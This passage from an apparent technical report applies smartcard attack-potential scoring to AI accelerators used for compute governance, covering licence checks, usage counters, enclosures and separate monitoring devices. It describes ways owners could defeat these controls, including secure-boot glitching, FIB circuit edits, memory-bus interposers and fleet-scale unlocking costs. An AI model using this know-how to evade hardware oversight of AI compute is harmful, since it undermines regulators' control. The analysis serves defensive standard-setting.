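The need for complex software earns points under both expertise and equipment. More importantly, the score may depend as much on how the laboratory worked as on how hard the attack is. Access to the source code accounts for 11 of the 29 points. The evaluators used it to look for weaknesses, but a real attacker might have found the same weakness without it by studying the compiled program for longer. The attack would then score 18, plus any points for the extra time.

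### Would two laboratories agree?

The rules leave much to the evaluator's judgment. ENISA tells laboratories to settle ambiguous expertise levels case by case, and says the boundaries between Standard, Specialized and Bespoke tools aren't always clear. It also says that no general guidance is possible on how to count time and expertise when an attack builds on an earlier evaluation.

Public certification documents can't show how much laboratories differ in rating the same attack, because they don't contain two laboratories' independent scores for one. In principle, this would be simple to measure. Researchers could give several laboratories the same attack description and test results, have them score the attack independently, and compare both the factor levels and the final bands. Janovsky and colleagues ran this kind of check on a much easier task for *Chain of trust*. Two researchers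 sorted 400 references between certificates by purpose. They agreed on 94 percent of the references when there were two categories, but only 82 percent when there were five.

A smartcard score requires up to eleven choices, most of them among four or more levels. Some errors would cancel out, and laboratories train for this work, so the sorting task is weak evidence of how often they actually agree. It still suggests that a buyer should ask for the factor levels as well as the total, because two laboratories can arrive at 31 points from quite different factor levels.

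### The trouble with software and chains of flaws

In a May 2026 presentation for GlobalPlatform, O'Donoghue criticised what the method measures more than how consistently laboratories apply it. Some of the smartcard factors hardly apply to other products. The number of samples matters mainly when an attack destroys chips, so it is almost irrelevant to a remote attack, as is the effort of removing a package. O'Donoghue also wants to distinguish between general skill in software analysis and prior experience with one developer's designs, which the smartcard table combines in a single expertise score.

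His example of the four-flaw attack on a Qualcomm chip shows a problem with the arithmetic. The attacker found a video-protection program inside the protected part of the chip, gained write access to its memory, ran his own code there and took over the protected operating system.

Suppose an attack chains four flaws, and an expert with Standard equipment needs six days to find each one. Each flaw alone scores 2 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment, a total of 8. Finding all four takes 24 days, which is under a month, so the chain scores 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, one point more than a single flaw. Adding the four separate scores would give 32, which is too high because the attacker has to become an expert only once.

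The true difficulty lies somewhere in between, and much of it comes from investigating flaws that can't be exploited, which the example leaves out. O'Donoghue says that most vulnerabilities are not exploitable, and that an attacker who can't control what the chip executes will usually crash it. An accurate estimate of the time would have to include the work spent on all those flaws. His group plans a catalogue of software and hardware attacks and a rating method that takes better account of software, including cases where nobody can demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable.

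### Why the industry keeps the method

The best argument for the smartcard method is how hard it is to rate attacks without a community like the one that supports it. When Andrukiewicz and Krawiec's laboratory had to test software at AVA_VAN.5, it found no commonly recognised source of attack methods. The laboratory had to devise the attacks, choose a rating table and justify the points it assigned. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec call it "a non-trivial achievement" for a community to agree on a shared set of values.

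Smartcard laboratories have had that agreement for years. They share the working group's sample calculations, a list of attack methods and a list of tools with price limits, and certification bodies settle doubtful cases. A point is still not a real unit of effort, but a developer who disputes a score can argue about something specific, such as whether the attack really needs a high-end FIB. If a laboratory only called an attack "difficult", its rating would be much harder to dispute. Despite O'Donoghue's objections, his group also starts from the smartcard method, and one of its aims is to make assessments easier to compare.

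The scores are probably more reliable for comparing similar attacks on similar chips than as absolute measurements. If one laboratory gives an attack 22 points on one chip and 33 on another, any bias in its judgement of expertise or equipment affects both totals. This argument is weaker for a new type of product, such as an accelerator, because laboratories have few earlier cases to compare it with.

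### How ratings age

A rating is based on the tools and knowledge available at the time of the evaluation. ENISA says its equipment tables will need revising from time to time, because computing power grows, tools get cheaper and easier to obtain, and new ones appear. Revising the tables doesn't help a chip that is already in use.

The 31-point attack in the earlier open-samples example shows how far a score could fall. An expert with a Bespoke tool searched for more than a month and ruined 50 chips, then needed under a week for each further chip.

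| Change since the evaluation | New total | Highest level the chip could meet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| A tool below 200,000 euros is now good enough | 27 | AVA_VAN.4 |
| Published methods also cut the search to under a week | 24 | AVA_VAN.3 |
| The search also needs fewer than ten chips | 22 | AVA_VAN.3 |

The chip has lost two levels although nobody has changed it. Re-evaluation can detect this. Janovsky and colleagues report that the German and Dutch certification bodies require it every 18 months for the oldest certificate in a composite product. The owner of an old chip can learn from a new evaluation that the chip has become easier to attack, but the evaluation can't strengthen the hardware.

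AI assistance could lower scores in the same way, mainly by reducing the time and expertise an attack needs. O'Donoghue lists agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) as a "new topic" in estimating how long it takes to find and exploit a software flaw. He doesn't suggest a number of points. If an AI system could turn a newly published paper into an attack that a less skilled attacker could carry out, the laboratory would have to decide whether the attack still needs an expert. ENISA counts online services as equipment, so the laboratory could rate an AI subscription as Standard equipment and the attacker as only proficient.

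The effect of AI assistance would depend heavily on the kind of attack. If it cut the search in the TPM-Fail estimate to under a day and allowed a proficient attacker to do it, identification would fall from 9 points to 4 and the total from 16 to 11, which is too low to earn a rating. For the invented FIB attack with a total of 29, cutting the search from six weeks to under one would lower the total by only 3 points. The attacker would still need the FIB machine, and ENISA would still count its operator as an expert.

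## What would have to be rated in an AI accelerator?

A rating for an AI accelerator would have to cover the functions that count and limit its work, as well as the keys that identify it. If a key is the only asset listed in the security target, an owner could disable the usage counter without breaking anything the certificate covers. The developer also has to decide how much hardware to include in the target of evaluation (TOE), which could be the root of trust, the whole package, an enclosure around the board or server, or a separate device that monitors the accelerator. Each choice leaves out something an owner could attack.

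### What would the owner want to break?

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe several governance mechanisms and how people might attack them. In one, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a private key, and the delay shows roughly how far away the chip is. In another, the chip needs a signed licence that allows a fixed amount of computing. When the licence runs out, the chip shuts down or slows down. These mechanisms depend on four things inside the chip:

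| Target | What the owner gains by defeating it |
|---|---|
| Attestation key | A copy of the key can sign false reports, or answer location checks from a place where the chip isn't |
| Check on firmware signatures | The chip runs firmware that ignores the rules |
| Usage counter or clock | The chip reports too little work, or an old licence stays valid |
| Logic that enforces a limit | The chip runs at full speed without a licence |

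How many chips the owner has to attack depends on the goal. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that stealing sensitive data may take only one compromised device, while escaping a licensing scheme could mean modifying thousands or millions. A limit on cluster size may be easier to evade, because O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a few compromised devices could pass training updates between two clusters that are supposed to be separate. An attack-potential rating doesn't reflect these differences, since its exploitation points cover only one further chip.

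### Bypassing a check can be easier than reading a key

Smartcards mostly protect secrets, but much of the data a governance mechanism relies on isn't secret and has to be protected from changes instead. In the licensing scheme, the chip stores the licence provider's public key so that it can recognise genuine licences. The owner gains nothing by reading that key, but if he can replace it with his own, he can issue himself as many licences as he likes. He could also benefit from resetting a usage counter, even though its value isn't secret.

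The firmware check is an obvious first thing to rate. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual attack, in which the attacker installs modified firmware and then glitches the supply voltage just as the chip checks the signature. Designers can make this attack harder by having the chip repeat important steps and compare the results.

On the RP2350 microcontroller, reading the keys with a focused ion beam (FIB) is estimated to score 26 to 30 points under the JIL smartcard method, while bypassing secure boot is estimated to score about 18 to 22. If an accelerator had the same weaknesses and its security target covered only the keys, its certificate could suggest a Moderate rating even though an attacker of much lower potential could remove the chip's limits by bypassing secure boot.

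A stolen key may also be less useful if extracting it destroys the chip. To hide a smuggled accelerator, the owner needs a copy of that accelerator's key to answer location checks from an approved site, but this is pointless if the accelerator no longer works. The key is still useful where any genuine chip's identity will do, for example to get an uncontrolled device accepted into a cluster.

The owner also has unlimited access to the power supply, the cooling and the software on the host computer. He can switch the chip off, which O'Gara and colleagues list as a possible way to tamper with a licensing mechanism. If losing power erased a counter or disabled a sensor, he would have an easy way to attack the mechanism.

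### Four possible targets

| Target of evaluation | What a certificate would cover | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust alone | Keys, start-up checks and signed reports | Counters and limits elsewhere on the chip, and the wiring to them |
| Whole package | All the dies, the memory stacks and the wiring between them | The board, the host processor and the network |
| Enclosure around the board or server | Attempts to get inside without detection or without triggering a response | Attacks through the normal connections, and anything done before the enclosure was sealed |
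| Separate verification hardware | The device's own keys, measurements and logic | The accelerator itself, and any work that the device can't observe |

The first choice is the closest to current practice, since the certificate for Qualcomm's phone chip covers only its secure processing unit.

### The root of trust alone

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that companies can build into data-centre chips, including GPUs and other accelerators. CHIPS Alliance (2024) maintains its specification, which reached version 2.0 in July 2025, and AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia are listed as contributors. The block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre in a modern manufacturing process, so a laboratory could examine it far more closely than a whole accelerator.

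The specification borrows its expertise levels from the JIL smartcard method and assumes that only an expert can use invasive tools. In its table of assets, threats to the secret seed in the chip's fuses come from experts, while a proficient attacker is enough for glitching attacks on the firmware-authentication keys and version numbers. This fits the pattern seen on the RP2350.

CHIPS Alliance excludes attacks that open the package or remove layers of the chip from Caliptra's scope. Yet the asset table lists an invasive attack in which an expert analyses the fuses, with shielding as the suggested defence. Physical countermeasures are also out of scope, so the chipmaker is responsible for the shield. The entry is therefore best read as a warning to chipmakers, not as evidence that a chip with Caliptra can withstand attack with a focused ion beam (FIB).

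The fuses are less useful to an attacker because they hold the seed in encrypted form. The hardware decrypts it at start-up with a key built into the circuit. The specification describes this as a class key, which suggests that many chips share it. An attacker would have to extract the class key once and then read the fuses of each chip. Suppose identifying the attack takes over a month and fewer than ten chips, and reading each further chip is as hard as on the RP2350. Identification would score 15 to 19 points, depending on whether it takes several experts and several bespoke tools, and exploitation would score 14. The total would be 29 to 33 points, which spans the threshold for AVA_VAN.5.

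Caliptra also lets the buyer of a chip program random data into spare fuses, and the chip then derives a new identity from that data. This helps a buyer who fears that somebody copied the original secret before delivery, but it does little for a regulator who suspects the buyer, because the buyer programs the data. The regulator would have to rely on the original identity, which can't be renewed.

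CHIPS Alliance also concedes that a physical attacker can "trivially nullify" any update or recovery function, wherever it sits. Such an attacker could therefore easily avoid a limit that only takes effect after an update. The chip would instead have to start in its restricted state and leave it only with a valid licence.

OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware project for roots of trust, follows the smartcard method more closely. The attacker profile in its *Threat Model* comes from version 3.2.1 of the JIL document and includes physical access and equipment up to the Bespoke level. The assets include the counters that stop someone from reinstalling old firmware. Companies that build a product with OpenPRoT have to list the threats to it, their defences and how they verified them. That would be a good start for a security target, but the threat model doesn't set a minimum score.

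A developer who publishes a chip's circuit description gives up some of the points for knowledge of the design, though the physical layout may still be confidential. OpenPRoT classes knowledge of the design as public and only the signing keys as Critical. Petrie and Aarne want open designs so that rival governments can check them for backdoors. For a governance mechanism, that ability is probably worth losing a few points.

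It isn't clear whether any current AI accelerator, or the root of trust inside one, holds a Common Criteria certificate. CHIPS Alliance leaves certification to the companies that build Caliptra into their chips. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) leaves details of certifications out of its scope. A buyer would have to search the certification bodies' public lists and then check that the security target names the exact chip. A certificate for one chip with Caliptra wouldn't carry over to another, because the fuses, sensors and layout may differ.

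Even a strong certificate would cover only the certified block. If a counter on another part of the chip sends its readings to the root of trust, an attacker can alter the signal on the way, and the root of trust will put a valid signature on the false reading. O'Gara and colleagues therefore argue that designers have to protect the communication between components as well as the components themselves.

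### The package and the wiring between dies

A modern accelerator package contains one or more processor dies and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They often sit on an interposer, a slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Some packages instead use bridges, smaller pieces of silicon under the edges of neighbouring dies. If the whole package were the target of evaluation, a certificate would cover the counters, the limiting logic and this wiring.

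The wires between dies are much coarser than those inside a die, so a cheaper tool may be able to cut them, which would lower the attack's score. But they are harder to reach, which would raise it. They run underneath the dies, and an attacker who comes from below has to remove material that also supplies the chip with power.

Take the invented FIB attack again, but suppose that the attacker wants to change one control signal between two dies. ENISA's extra points for the package then make these differences:

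| Package | Low-end FIB is enough | High-end FIB needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not part of the TOE, or low effort | 25 (AVA_VAN.4) | 29 (AVA_VAN.4) |
| Medium effort | 28 (AVA_VAN.4) | 32 (AVA_VAN.5) |
| High effort | 31 (AVA_VAN.5) | 35 (AVA_VAN.5) |

An interposer package resembles the glued pair of chips that ENISA gives as an example of high effort, but a laboratory would have to show that opening the package takes several experts and rare tools. The laboratory would also have to decide whether the interposer is part of the package or part of the circuit under attack, so that it doesn't count the effort of reaching the wires twice.

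The same package may not make a laser attack any harder. These dies usually sit face down, with the back of the silicon towards the cooler, so an attacker can remove the cooler, thin the silicon and aim a laser at the root of trust without touching the interposer. That could well count as low effort. The laboratory would have to judge the package separately for each attack, and a difficult interposer shouldn't add points to an attack that avoids it.

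Reading everything that passes between the processor and the memory would be much harder than changing one signal. Petrie and Aarne put the memory traffic of Nvidia's H100 accelerator at about 3 terabytes per second, spread over very many wires. Encryption would protect the contents of this traffic, but they estimate it would take about 11 percent of the chip's computing power, compared with 3 percent for encrypting the fast links between accelerators. A counter or limit would be better protected on the same die as the logic it controls. Petrie and Aarne expect signals that stay within a chip to be much harder to modify.

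An attacker could also recombine the parts of a package or board. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. They suggest that components could compare identifiers and stop working in a new combination.

The main drawback of this target is its size. An accelerator has far more circuitry than a smartcard chip, most of it unrelated to governance. If the laboratory still had only about three person-months, it would examine each function less thoroughly. A change of memory supplier could also require at least a review. A better target would probably include the relevant parts of the package, such as the root of trust, the counters, the limiting logic and the connections between them, and leave out the arithmetic units.

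### What Nvidia's confidential computing leaves out

Nvidia already sells accelerators with hardware security features, which it calls confidential computing. They are meant to let a customer run software on somebody else's machine without the operator seeing the data. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a root of trust on the GPU verifies a key fused into the chip, and that the GPU starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia developed these protections over several generations. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists authenticated firmware in the V100, encrypted firmware in the T4 and an external chip to check the firmware in the Ampere generation.

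Data travels to the GPU encrypted, but according to the security company Edgeless Systems, everything runs unencrypted inside an H100. Nvidia's engineers explain in ACM Queue that a protected region of the GPU's memory lets it process data at full speed. The region protects the data from other software, but it wouldn't stop someone who could read the wires between the processor and its memory.

Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia didn't claim its confidential computing was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of informal notes by a writer called ksayid, lists three things as out of scope: opening the chip, probing the memory in the package, and an operator refusing to run the customer's job. Those exclusions are reasonable for a cloud customer, who trusts the provider not to take its GPUs apart, but they leave out the attacks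 that matter when the chip's owner is the suspect.

Outsiders can check only part of the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study, pieced together how the system works from what its authors call fragmented and incomplete information. Only the driver's kernel module was open source, so they had to infer how some other components work.

Some features that protect customers would also hinder governance. Edgeless Systems reports that an H100 in confidential mode turns off its performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne list the same counters as a possible source of evidence about a workload. They also note that confidential mode prevents other devices from reading the GPU's memory directly, which a separate monitoring device might need to do. A security target for governance would have to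 require that a trusted meter can read these data and that no one else can.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in 2025 showed what can happen outside the boundary of the accelerator. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all targeted confidential computing on server processors, which encrypt the data they keep in ordinary memory modules. The researchers placed a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket. (This board is also called an interposer, but it has nothing to do with the silicon inside an accelerator package.)

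| Attack | Reported hardware cost | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About 50 dollars | Broke the memory protection of Intel and AMD server processors with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Under 1,000 dollars | Extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Under 1,000 dollars | Extracted attestation keys from newer servers with DDR5 memory |

All three score low under the smartcard method. If an expert needs more than a month to develop one of them with Standard equipment and public information, identification gets 11 points, or 12 if it takes over four months. Repeating the attack gets 7 points if a proficient attacker can do it within a day, and 10 if it takes an expert up to a week. The total is 18 to 22, which is Basic or Enhanced-Basic. The chip would fail at AVA_VAN.4 even though the attack doesn't require opening the package.

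TEE.fail is the most relevant to accelerators because it also used the stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU confidential computing. Nvidia's engineers explain in ACM Queue that the GPU relies on a protected virtual machine on the host processor. An attacker who can forge the host's attestation can make a customer believe that a job is running under protection when it isn't, even if the GPU's own hardware works perfectly. A certificate for the GPU's root of trust, or even for its whole package, would therefore not have covered this attack.

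The score may also be too high. The extracted key belongs to one machine, but if the verifier accepts any genuine key, the attacker can use it to vouch for many machines. The device key then works like a class key, and without the exploitation points the total would be only 11 or 12, too low for any rating. A regulator can prevent this by keeping a register of devices and checking that each key is used for only one of them, but the value of the rating then depends partly on a register that no laboratory evaluates.

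### An enclosure around the board or server

An enclosure could protect the memory sockets and the wiring on the board as well as the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne propose this as part of a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator and checks whether its work follows agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which keeps the owner from tampering with the accelerator or the guarantee processor. The enclosure might hold one chip, a circuit board, a tray of accelerators or a whole rack.

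Laboratories can already rate such a product with the security-box method, but the security target has to specify what the enclosure must do. Petrie and Aarne think evidence of tampering is enough for checking past use. To enforce future limits, the enclosure would also have to disable the accelerator permanently before the owner can bypass them. If the target requires only evidence, an attacker who cuts a visible hole hasn't succeeded, so that attack wouldn't count against the product, and the certificate would be useful only if someone inspects the enclosure.

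How the accelerator is disabled can also affect the score. One option is a key that depends on the physical properties of the enclosure, so that any damage changes the key and the chip can no longer decrypt its firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker would have to obtain that firmware only once to unlock all his devices, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. In this respect, the firmware is much like a class key. Another option is to destroy parts of the circuit, which would force the attacker to repair every chip.

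Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating in April 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. All four are security modules, which produce far less heat than an accelerator. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the air or liquid that cools it has to pass through or along the enclosure, where every opening is another possible way in for an attacker. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air channels with a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path. The enclosure would monitor the foam's shape by radio. Laboratories rating such a design would have few earlier cases to compare it with.

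Repairs are just as awkward. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report that training Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If technicians can open the enclosure for repairs, the laboratory also has to examine the procedure for resealing it. Otherwise, the owner needs spare accelerators inside each enclosure. A larger enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit one particular board, but one successful break-in exposes everything inside.

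### Separate verification hardware

The fourth option is to leave the accelerator as it is and rate a device that monitors it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify what large AI clusters are doing. Two use separate hardware, one with devices that intercept the data passing between accelerators and the other with sensors that measure things like power use. Of the other four, one relies on features inside the chips and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers.

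Baker and colleagues think that features inside the chip could offer the clearest view of what the chip is doing. However, they see severe security problems with these features, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust. Insecure chips might have to be replaced. Designers could build separate devices with security as the main aim and add them to existing accelerators.

The second advantage could save years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in FlexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Changing the designs would take one to four years, and the old chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their importance. Evaluation could lengthen the first period.

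A separate device would also suit a laboratory better. It can be small and run cool enough for a conventional tamper-detecting case, and one certified design could serve several kinds of accelerator. But it might not be as simple as a smartcard, because Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would take roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

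The certificate wouldn't show that the device can detect every job. Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor in the network interface, which carries each accelerator's traffic to and from the wider network. But in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 accelerators exchange data over separate links that bypass that interface. A device there could miss a job that stays within one rack, unless it can also read the accelerators' memory. Even then, a skilled attacker might falsify the data before it reaches the device. Power sensors would detect that the rack was busy, but someone would still have to work out what it was computing. None of this hardware can detect a data centre that the owner never declared.

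The owner can also unplug the device. If the device only reports, an inspector can treat a missing report as a warning and follow it up. But if it enforces a limit, the accelerator itself has to refuse to run when the device is missing, and an owner could try to bypass that refusal with the same voltage glitches and lasers as any other check. Separate hardware can therefore measure and report, but a scheme that enforces limits still needs a rated root of trust in the accelerator.

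## How could a rating become a tamper-resistance requirement?

It isn't clear whether anyone has formally proposed an AVA_VAN level for AI accelerators. OpenPRoT's threat model comes close by using the JIL attacker profile, but it sets no minimum score. Research on governance mechanisms usually describes attackers by who they are or how much they can spend. European law already uses AVA_VAN levels for other kinds of chip. A regulator could combine these approaches into a requirement for accelerators. The regulator would have to decide what to protect and from whom, estimate how many chips an attacker needs to unlock, and turn that estimate into minimum scores that a laboratory can test chips against.

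### Which attackers matter?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 governance mechanisms, sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties, and Ansari expects them mostly to modify firmware or exploit flaws in licence checks. Well-resourced non-state groups can also measure a chip's emissions or glitch its voltage. Nation states have failure-analysis laboratories, where they can edit circuits with a focused ion beam, probe them or reverse engineer the whole chip.

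In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) considers a more specific attacker, a secret non-state project with about a billion dollars and strong hardware expertise. He wants to stop such a project from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. A more ambitious aim is to stop a state that openly attacks chips in its possession.

A 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, has a finer scale. Its five operational-capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, describe operations to steal AI models, from an amateur with a few days to a top-priority state operation that lasts years.

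A regulator can match an attacker with an AVA_VAN level by estimating the highest-scoring attack the attacker could carry out and choosing a level whose threshold is above that score. The levels in this table are rough estimates made this way.

| Attacker | Resources or methods | AVA_VAN level needed |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's OC1 | One person, several days, up to 1,000 dollars | 2 |
| RAND's OC2 | One person, several weeks, up to 10,000 dollars | 3 or 4 |
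| Ansari's commercial actor | Modified firmware, flaws in licence checks | 3, or 4 if it rents equipment |
| Ansari's non-state group | Emission measurements, voltage glitches | 4 or 5 |
| RAND's OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to 1 million dollars | 5 |
| RAND's OC4 | About 100 people, a year, up to 10 million dollars, state support | 5 is the closest |
| Petrie's secret project | About 1 billion dollars, hardware expertise | 5 is the closest |
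| Ansari's nation state | FIB editing, probing, full reverse engineering | 5 is the closest |
| RAND's OC5 | About 1,000 people, several years, up to 1 billion dollars | 5 is the closest |

The draft standard *Cybersecurity requirements for smartcards or similar devices, including secure elements*, from CEN, one of the EU's standards bodies, gives some support for this matching. It recommends AVA_VAN.4 where attackers such as universities and criminal organisations can measure emissions, inject faults and reverse engineer a chip on a limited budget. It recommends AVA_VAN.5 where attackers have long time frames, large budgets, highly specialised equipment and deep expertise.

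Ansari's commercial tier probably understates what a company could do. A company that can afford thousands of accelerators can also rent a laser microscope for 300 dollars an hour. It may prefer a firmware attack because that is cheaper, but once the firmware is fixed it could turn to physical attacks, and a level chosen on the basis of that preference would be too low. The glitching attacks on the RP2350 microcontroller, estimated at 18 to 22 points, need neither a large budget nor rare tools. AVA_VAN.4, which has a threshold of 25 points, is therefore a safer minimum than AVA_VAN.3 even against ordinary companies.

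AVA_VAN.5 leaves little margin against RAND's OC3. Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon chip would have cost about 200,000 dollars commercially and is estimated at 28 to 36 points. An OC3 team of ten professionals with a million dollars could probably carry out some attacks that score above 31. AVA_VAN.5 is the highest level available, but the attackers in the last four rows may still be able to break a chip that meets it.

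### How many chips must an attacker unlock?

Before setting a score, the regulator has to specify what the chip must protect, such as the usage counter and the logic that enforces a limit, and which hardware the laboratory will attack. It can then work out how many chips an attacker would have to unlock. That could be a few, if the attacker wants to link two clusters that are supposed to be separate, or the 10,000 or more that Petrie considers.

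For an attacker who wants to make or save money, the number follows from three amounts. Let *F* be the cost of finding the attack, *c* the cost of repeating it on one more chip, and *v* the value that unlocking adds to a chip. The attack pays once the number of chips is greater than

*F* / (*v* − *c*).

Suppose unlocking a chip adds 20,000 dollars to its value, finding the attack costs 5 million dollars, and each chip then costs 350 dollars to unlock. The attacker would profit after unlocking 255 chips. If unlocking cost more than 20,000 dollars per chip, the attacker would lose money however many chips they had.

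This calculation is less useful when the attacker can't legally buy accelerators at any price. An unlocked chip may be worth far more to that attacker than its market price, and a state may not care whether the attack makes a profit. The limit is then how many chips the attacker can process with the machines, people and time available.

### Two attacks with the same total

These two invented attacks on an accelerator both score 31 points under the JIL smartcard method, the minimum for AVA_VAN.5.

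| Factor | A: finding | A: repeating | B: finding | B: repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over four months: 6 | Under an hour: 0 | Over a month: 5 | Under a month: 6 |
| Expertise | Multiple Expert: 7 | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge | Sensitive: 4 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 30: 1 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Multiple Bespoke: 7 | Specialized: 4 | Bespoke: 5 | Bespoke: 6 |
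| Subtotal | 25 | 6 | 15 | 16 |

Attack A is much harder to find. But once someone has written the script, a moderately skilled technician can unlock a chip in less than an hour, so 10,000 chips would take less than 10,000 hours. At 180 working hours a month, the figure used in the security-box method, one bench would finish in less than five years and two benches in less than three.

Attack B takes up to a month per chip, so 10,000 chips could take 1.8 million hours, or about 830 years on a single machine. The "under a month" row applies only to attacks that take longer than a week, so even the fastest version would need about 185 machine-years. Attack B is therefore at least 40 times slower than attack A across the whole fleet, but a certificate would show the same AVA_VAN level for both.

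Ansari argues that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for very capable attackers, but that may be too optimistic. If attack B costs 350 dollars an hour, the price Tarnovsky's project paid for an electron microscope, attacking each chip would cost between 14,000 and 63,000 dollars, and attacking 10,000 chips would cost between 140 and 630 million. Petrie's billion-dollar project could afford this. Keeping between 62 and 278 FIB stations running for three years without anyone noticing would be harder.

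### Minimum scores for each phase

A minimum score for exploitation would rule out attack A. Choosing that score means working backwards from the attacker's capacity. Petrie and Aarne estimate that old accelerators take 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their importance, so three years is a reasonable period to plan for. This table shows how long the attack must take per chip for an attacker to need three years to get through 10,000 chips.

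| Benches the attacker can run | Working hours in three years | Minimum time per chip | Time row that guarantees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,480 | 39 minutes | Under one day (3 points) |
| 10 | 64,800 | 6.5 hours | Under one week (4 points) |
| 100 | 648,000 | 65 hours | Over one month (8 points) |

An attacker who works around the clock gets about four times as many hours from each bench as one who works normal working hours, so the regulator should count ten benches used around the clock as forty.

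A minimum score doesn't guarantee any of these times. An attack that takes less than an hour per chip but needs experts in several fields and several bespoke tools scores 14 for exploitation, while one that takes an expert with a FIB most of a day scores only 13. An exploitation minimum of 13 would allow both, although the higher-scoring attack could be much quicker to repeat. Each time row also covers a wide range of hours. At 350 dollars an hour, attack B pays for itself if it takes 40 hours per chip and unlocking adds 20,000 dollars of value, but not if it takes 180. The requirement should therefore state a minimum number of hours per chip alongside the minimum score.

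A minimum identification score matters most when an attacker needs to unlock only a few chips. Attack B would need less than a year on one machine to unlock ten chips, so its 16 exploitation points offer little protection in that case. But the identification score can't exceed 20 if the attacker needs only public information and few samples, and neither the package nor special test samples add points. Any search longer than four months by experts in several fields with several bespoke tools gets that same score. A mechanism that fails once a handful of chips are unlocked therefore can't rely on an identification score to stop a very well-funded attacker.

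The regulator could also decide that some points don't count. An owner with thousands of accelerators has plenty of samples and may be able to get design documents from a supplier or a former employee. If the laboratory gave no points for samples or design documents, attack A's score would drop from 31 to 26 and fail the requirement, while attack B's would stay at 31. A chip would then need at least 11 exploitation points to pass, because identification could contribute at most 20. The laboratory would still report the ordinary total for the certificate and apply the stricter calculation as an extra condition.

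### A design that makes repetition slow

Petrie's off-switch shows how designers could make an attack harder to repeat. He would spread thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator, each controlling a simple but essential operation such as routing data or adding numbers. When the chip starts, every block has a usage allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser returns a licence signed for that number. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance and subtracts one for each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the computation.

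The main version of the design stores only public keys, so an attacker gains nothing by reading them. Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

Suppose the attacker has to edit 5,000 blocks with a FIB and each edit takes ten minutes. One chip would take about 833 hours, more than four months. Exploitation would score 20 points: 10 for time, 4 for an expert and 6 for the FIB. Editing 10,000 chips would take almost 3,900 machine-years. A laboratory could measure a sample of the edits and extrapolate instead of making all 5,000.

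That estimate assumes that the blocks fail separately. If all the blocks had the same logical flaw, one software attack could unlock the whole chip, and the exploitation score would fall sharply. An attacker might also rewrite a workload to use only circuits that no block controls. Petrie suggests combining several block designs, inspecting the layout for ungated paths, and having the blocks make their checks at random times so that a single voltage glitch can't disrupt them all.

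Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against glitching and emission measurements. These defences take up considerable space in smartcards and payment terminals. A laboratory should therefore test one block thoroughly before anyone counts having thousands of blocks as an advantage.

### Writing the protection profile

A protection profile would turn the minimum scores into requirements that any chipmaker could design for. A suitable starting point is the *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip* profile of October 2023, which is for security blocks built into larger chips. *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), a draft from the EU's electrotechnical standards body CENELEC, lists it among the profiles that a secure chip can follow.

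That profile could cover the root of trust, but a regulator would have to add governance functions, such as the usage counter, the licence check and the connection to the logic that slows the chip down. Common Criteria lets a profile be extended with separate modules and packages, so the regulator wouldn't need to write a new one.

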